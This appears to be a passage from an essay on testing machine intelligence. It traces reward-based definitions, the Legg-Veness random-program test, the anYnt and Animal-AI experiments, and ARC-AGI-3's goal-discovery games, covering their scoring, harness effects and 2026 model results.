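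Rewards are one kind of observation here, alongside demonstrations and instructions. The agent may ignore them, or learn to maximise them if that is the pattern in its observations. It can use language but does not need it. A language model trained only to predict text works similarly, since it acts by continuing the text it is given.

In this theory, success means only matching the pattern, so the ideal imitator copies any detours in it, as an action-signalling learner does. Ortega says his results do not show that the agent gets a high reward or is safe.

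### A reward that the agent does not see

A defender of reward can reply that these proposals still use reward, but in a different place. Legg and Hutter say that seemingly any game, challenge, problem or test fits their framework. A tester can turn the C-Test into an environment by giving a reward of 1 for each right answer, whether or not the agent ever learns its score. Curiosity can also be expressed as a reward, as in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), which gives an agent an internal reward whenever its model of the world improves.

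| Proposal | The number to maximise | How the agent knows what counts | Is language needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-based AIXI | Utility of the history | Built in | No |
| Information-seeking agent | Information gained | Built in | No |
| C-Test | Right answers, weighted by difficulty | Built in or explained | Only if explained |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Percentage over ten abilities | Mostly explained | Yes |
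| Chollet | Skill gained, relative to knowledge and experience | From feedback | No |
| Goertzel | Weighted achievement of goals | From a goal input | A code for goals |
| Ortega | Agreement with the pattern | From examples | No |

The defender is right that each proposal contains a number someone could call a reward. But Legg and Hutter also wanted an agent to learn its goal from reward, and it cannot learn from a number it never sees. Suppose a tester runs the Two Coins Game with fair coins in two versions, one that rewards right guesses and one that rewards wrong guesses, and hides the rewards. The agent sees only the coins, which behave the same way in both. Any guess that wins in one version loses in the other, so every agent averages exactly 50% wins over the two, however intelligent it is. If the agent can see the rewards, it can learn to win 50% of rounds in the first version and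 75% in the second, an average of 62.5%. A tester who hides the rewards has to tell the agent which version it is playing, or test only agents built for that version.

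## Tests in which the agent must find out its goal

A tester who lets an agent see its rewards does not have to explain anything else. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) used this idea to turn Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence into a test that a computer can run.

### Random programs as environments

Since nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, Legg and Veness estimate it by drawing environments at random. They generate random symbols until these form a complete program, then run the program as an environment. A program that is one bit longer is half as likely to come up, so the sampling itself applies the definition's weights. The agent's score is its average total reward over the $N$ programs drawn:

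$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

where $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the total reward agent $\pi$ collects in one trial with program $p_i$.

The programs are in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random values. In each cycle, the program receives the agent's recent actions as input. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. A very short program might read an action and write it back as the reward. The highest-numbered action then brings the highest reward, a goal that nobody chose, and the agent has to discover it by trying different actions.

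Legg and Veness ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed in sign, so an agent that acts at random scores zero. They compared six agents:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action with equal probability |
| Freq | Takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring its observations |
| Q(0), a form of Q-learning | Estimates the future reward from each action in each situation |
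| Q(λ) | Does the same, but passes credit back over several steps at once |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

In trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order of the table. MC-AIXI led in these trials but not in shorter ones, because its complicated model took longer to learn. Its score rose consistently when it simulated more futures, but lengthening its memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

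This is the ranking that Legg and Veness expected. It is only modest evidence for the test, since a test that favoured more elaborate learning algorithms would have given the same result. The ranking also stayed the same after several small changes to the reference machine, such as using more symbols or writing the observation before the reward. This is reassuring about ordinary machines, but Leike and Hutter later proved that a badly chosen one can give almost any agent a high score.

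Legg and Veness also had to drop the rule that an environment's rewards never add up to more than 1, because nobody can check in practice whether a random program will satisfy it. They used trials of a fixed length instead. No people took the test, and they might have found it baffling, since many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness when they looked at programs about 30 symbols long.

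### People and a simple program on the same tasks

A Spanish-led project called anYnt gave people and a program the same tasks. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment, in which the player moves between squares on a screen. Two other figures, Good and Evil, repeat the same sequence of moves. Good leaves a positive reward in the squares it visits, and Evil leaves a negative one. The player can see both figures but has to find out which is which.

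Twenty people from a university department each played seven rounds, which had between three and nine squares and 350 moves in total. The program, an ordinary version of Q-learning, received its rewards as numbers, while the people saw an upward arrow in a green circle for a gain and a downward arrow in a red circle for a loss. On a scale where random play averages 0, the people scored 0.237 on average and the program 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant.

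Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. They had also helped the program by trying 400 combinations of settings, in 1,000 practice sessions each, and keeping the best. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later suggested several other reasons for the result in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. The environments were small and free of noise, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player. Each round was independent, so people could not apply what they learned in one round to the next. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

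The small size of the environments cannot fully explain why the people did no better than the program. With three squares, there are only 18 ways to arrange the player, Good and Evil, and a program can store a value for each action in every arrangement. With nine squares, there are 648 arrangements and only 80 moves, yet the people still did no better.

The test also gave the player very little to find out about the goal, since learning which of two figures to follow takes only one bit of information. After that, the player mostly had to memorise an arbitrary sequence of moves, which gave people little chance to use what they know about the world.

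The anYnt researchers also objected to sampling environments according to Legg and Hutter's weights, because hard problems would then count for almost nothing. In many random environments, the agent's actions have no effect, so these environments cannot distinguish between agents. The researchers therefore built environments in which actions always affect the rewards.

### Tasks from animal experiments

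The Animal-AI environment, released in 2019, takes its tasks from studies of animal cognition. A program moves around a simulated arena and receives a reward when it reaches food, which may be behind a barrier or out of sight. Food is always the goal, so a program that has learned this in training can fail a new task only because it cannot get to the food. This largely avoids the problem with Zentall's pigeons, which may have scored low because they misunderstood the task.

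In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were much better at making detours and keeping track of hidden food. Both did poorly at using tools. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues found that children also did better than the language models of the time. The models that have since mastered ARC-AGI-3 are far stronger, so this result may not apply to them.

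### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can discover the goal as well as reach it. François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released this set of 135 small computer games in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having no instructions, no rules and no stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers followed Chollet's rule against learned symbols and excluded even conventions such as green for "go". The anYnt experiment had used that convention to show people their rewards.

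According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The instruction to win corresponds to Legg and Hutter's narrow goal. The player still has to discover the broad goal, which is what counts as winning in this particular game.

Each game has several levels, and the player moves to the next level by meeting the current one's winning condition. In Legg and Hutter's framework, this would be a reward of 1 for finishing a level and 0 for every other move, which is sparse like the reward for opening the lock. The designers aimed for levels that a random player solves at most once in 10,000 attempts. At those odds, learning whether an attempt succeeded gives only about 0.0015 bits of information on average, so the player has to learn mostly from what it sees on the screen.

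The first level is easy and introductory, and gives the player an example of winning. One example may fit several goals, as in CoinRun. Suppose the first level ends when the player pushes a block onto a marked square in the corner. The goal could be to cover the mark or to put the block in the corner. If the mark is somewhere else in the second level, the player can find out which goal is correct.

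Ten members of the public tried each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation considered only games that at least two of the ten had finished. ARC Prize's statement that humans score 100% therefore means that some people can finish each game, not that a typical person would finish them all.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by how many actions it needs, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

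$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 100, it scores 1%. In the official tests a model would not get that far, because the foundation stops it after five times the median number of human actions. A completed level therefore earns at least about 4%, and an unfinished one earns nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can think for as long as it likes between them.

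Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths.

| Performance in a game with five levels | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes only the first level, as efficiently as people | 6.7% |
| Finishes the first three levels as efficiently as people, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as people | 25% |
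| Finishes all five levels as efficiently as people | 100% |

A model that slowly solves every level can therefore score lower than one that never finishes the game. Squaring the ratio is meant to penalise blind search. In a trial competition in 2025, the winning program learned which actions changed the screen, then searched among them for a winning combination. Such a program can complete a level without working out what the goal is.

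The model is scored partly on how many actions it takes, but the prompt does not mention this. A model that treats winning as all that matters might reasonably explore every corner of a level. The people who set the baseline were in a similar position, since they received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved.

The baseline has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the foundation originally used the second-best of ten players. By April it used roughly the middle player among those who had finished the level. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions, and a model takes 28. The model scores 13% against the original baseline of 10 and 25% against the later baseline of 14. The change affects scores in the middle of the range but makes little difference to a model that finishes almost no levels.

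### From less than 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. An agent could score 0.5% by finishing only the first level, at human efficiency, in about one game out of 13. Eight months later, the best score was 100%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
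| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% both scandalously good and scandalously bad, and noted that the trend pointed to a solved benchmark by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July. It solved five games that no model had solved before and translated some tasks into algebra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

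Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of interactive puzzles, give some support to this possibility, though they cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

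ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on games whose contents the foundation does not publish. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used this to plan its moves. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions on average, and adds that ARC Prize does not regard a solved benchmark as proof of artificial general intelligence.

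These scores do not account for cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human players at most about $20 per game, so a measure that included cost would still rank people well ahead.

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. The competition itself required entries to be open source and able to run offline, and the research group Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

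### Memory between moves

The same model can score 62.7% or 99.9% depending on its harness, the software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets Astra carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it becomes too long.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after publishing the results. The headline is misleading about the source of the score, because the adapter gives the model no information about the games or how to win them. It only lets the model keep thoughts it has already had, as human players do. The standard harness makes it easier to compare companies' models on equal terms, but the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people.

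Astra's other results also suggest that memory is the main difficulty. With the standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. Since the model can solve nearly every game when it remembers its reasoning, it must be able to work out the goals.

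Chollet drew a similar distinction in July, after OpenAI had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3% by preserving its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. Such knowledge can raise scores greatly. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness on three of the public games, and it raised the older model Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game. On a further game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

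### How players work out the goal

A player can infer the goal from what happened just before a level ended, or guess it from the goals that games usually have. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to say what they were thinking as they played. They collected 144 successful runs by 64 people on the 25 public games, and compared them with 119 successful runs by language models in harnesses built by other researchers.

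People sometimes recognised the goal before they had any evidence from winning. In one maze-like game, a player identified the green endpoint as the goal before the 14th action but reached it only at the 23rd. Of all the rules that Liu and colleagues tracked, people recognised 4.0% before seeing them take effect, while the language models recognised between 7.3% and 11.3%, depending on the model and harness.

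Both groups also compared the games with ones they already knew, in 25.7% of human runs and 21.8% of model runs. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the object did not behave like one. One model correctly compared a game to peg solitaire.

Such comparisons can also mislead a player. The foundation analysed 160 runs from the spring, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The models repeatedly mistook games for Tetris, Pong or other classics that they only slightly resembled, and then wasted actions playing by the wrong rules.

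In other runs, the models learned the controls but not the goal. Opus 4.7 discovered within six steps that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to use them to copy a picture in the corner of the screen. In another game, it found the right way to place objects, but then aimed for the wrong target and tracked a progress bar that did not exist. The unclear goal was a separate difficulty in these games, because the model already had the actions it needed.

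Successful players were often unsure of the goal as well. Liu and colleagues recorded 57 occasions on which people had not worked out a level's goal and 83 on which models had not. The models had at least one candidate goal on 79 of their 83 occasions, and the people on 36 of their 57. People were also more willing to try something just to see what would happen, which made up 40.6% of their information-gathering actions but only 10.7% of the models'. Testing a particular idea made up about half in both groups.

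To guess what a picture in the corner is for, a player has to ask why someone put it there. The player is then treating the game partly as a message from its designer, much as an action-signalling learner treats a reward. This method works in ARC-AGI-3 because people designed the games for other people to solve. It would be useless in Legg and Veness's test, where the environments are random programs and the rewards are the only evidence of what counts as success.

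### Finding the goal and reaching it

A score on ARC-AGI-3 combines how quickly a player understands a game with how well it plays afterwards. The think-aloud study partly separates the two. After a rule first took effect, people took an average of 90.8 actions to recognise it, and the models took 24.4. Once they had recognised all the main rules of a level, people needed another 95.1 actions to finish it, and the models needed 49.2. Much of the people's disadvantage therefore came after they had understood the rules.

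These figures do not compare people and models on equal terms. The researchers had told people that a detailed commentary mattered more than speed, and they used only successful runs. The models had harnesses built for games of this kind, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Models' conclusions are also easier to identify because models write them down, which may help to explain why Liu and colleagues found 593 mistaken conclusions about the rules in the models' records and only 15 in the people's.

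Liu and colleagues suggest making prior knowledge less useful by building games whose rules contradict familiar expectations. A tester could also make pairs of games that look identical but have opposite winning conditions, like the two versions of the Two Coins Game. For example, the player might win one game by moving a block onto a mark and the other by moving it off. A guess based on appearance would be right in one game and wrong in the other, so a player could do well in both only by learning from the signal that a level had ended.
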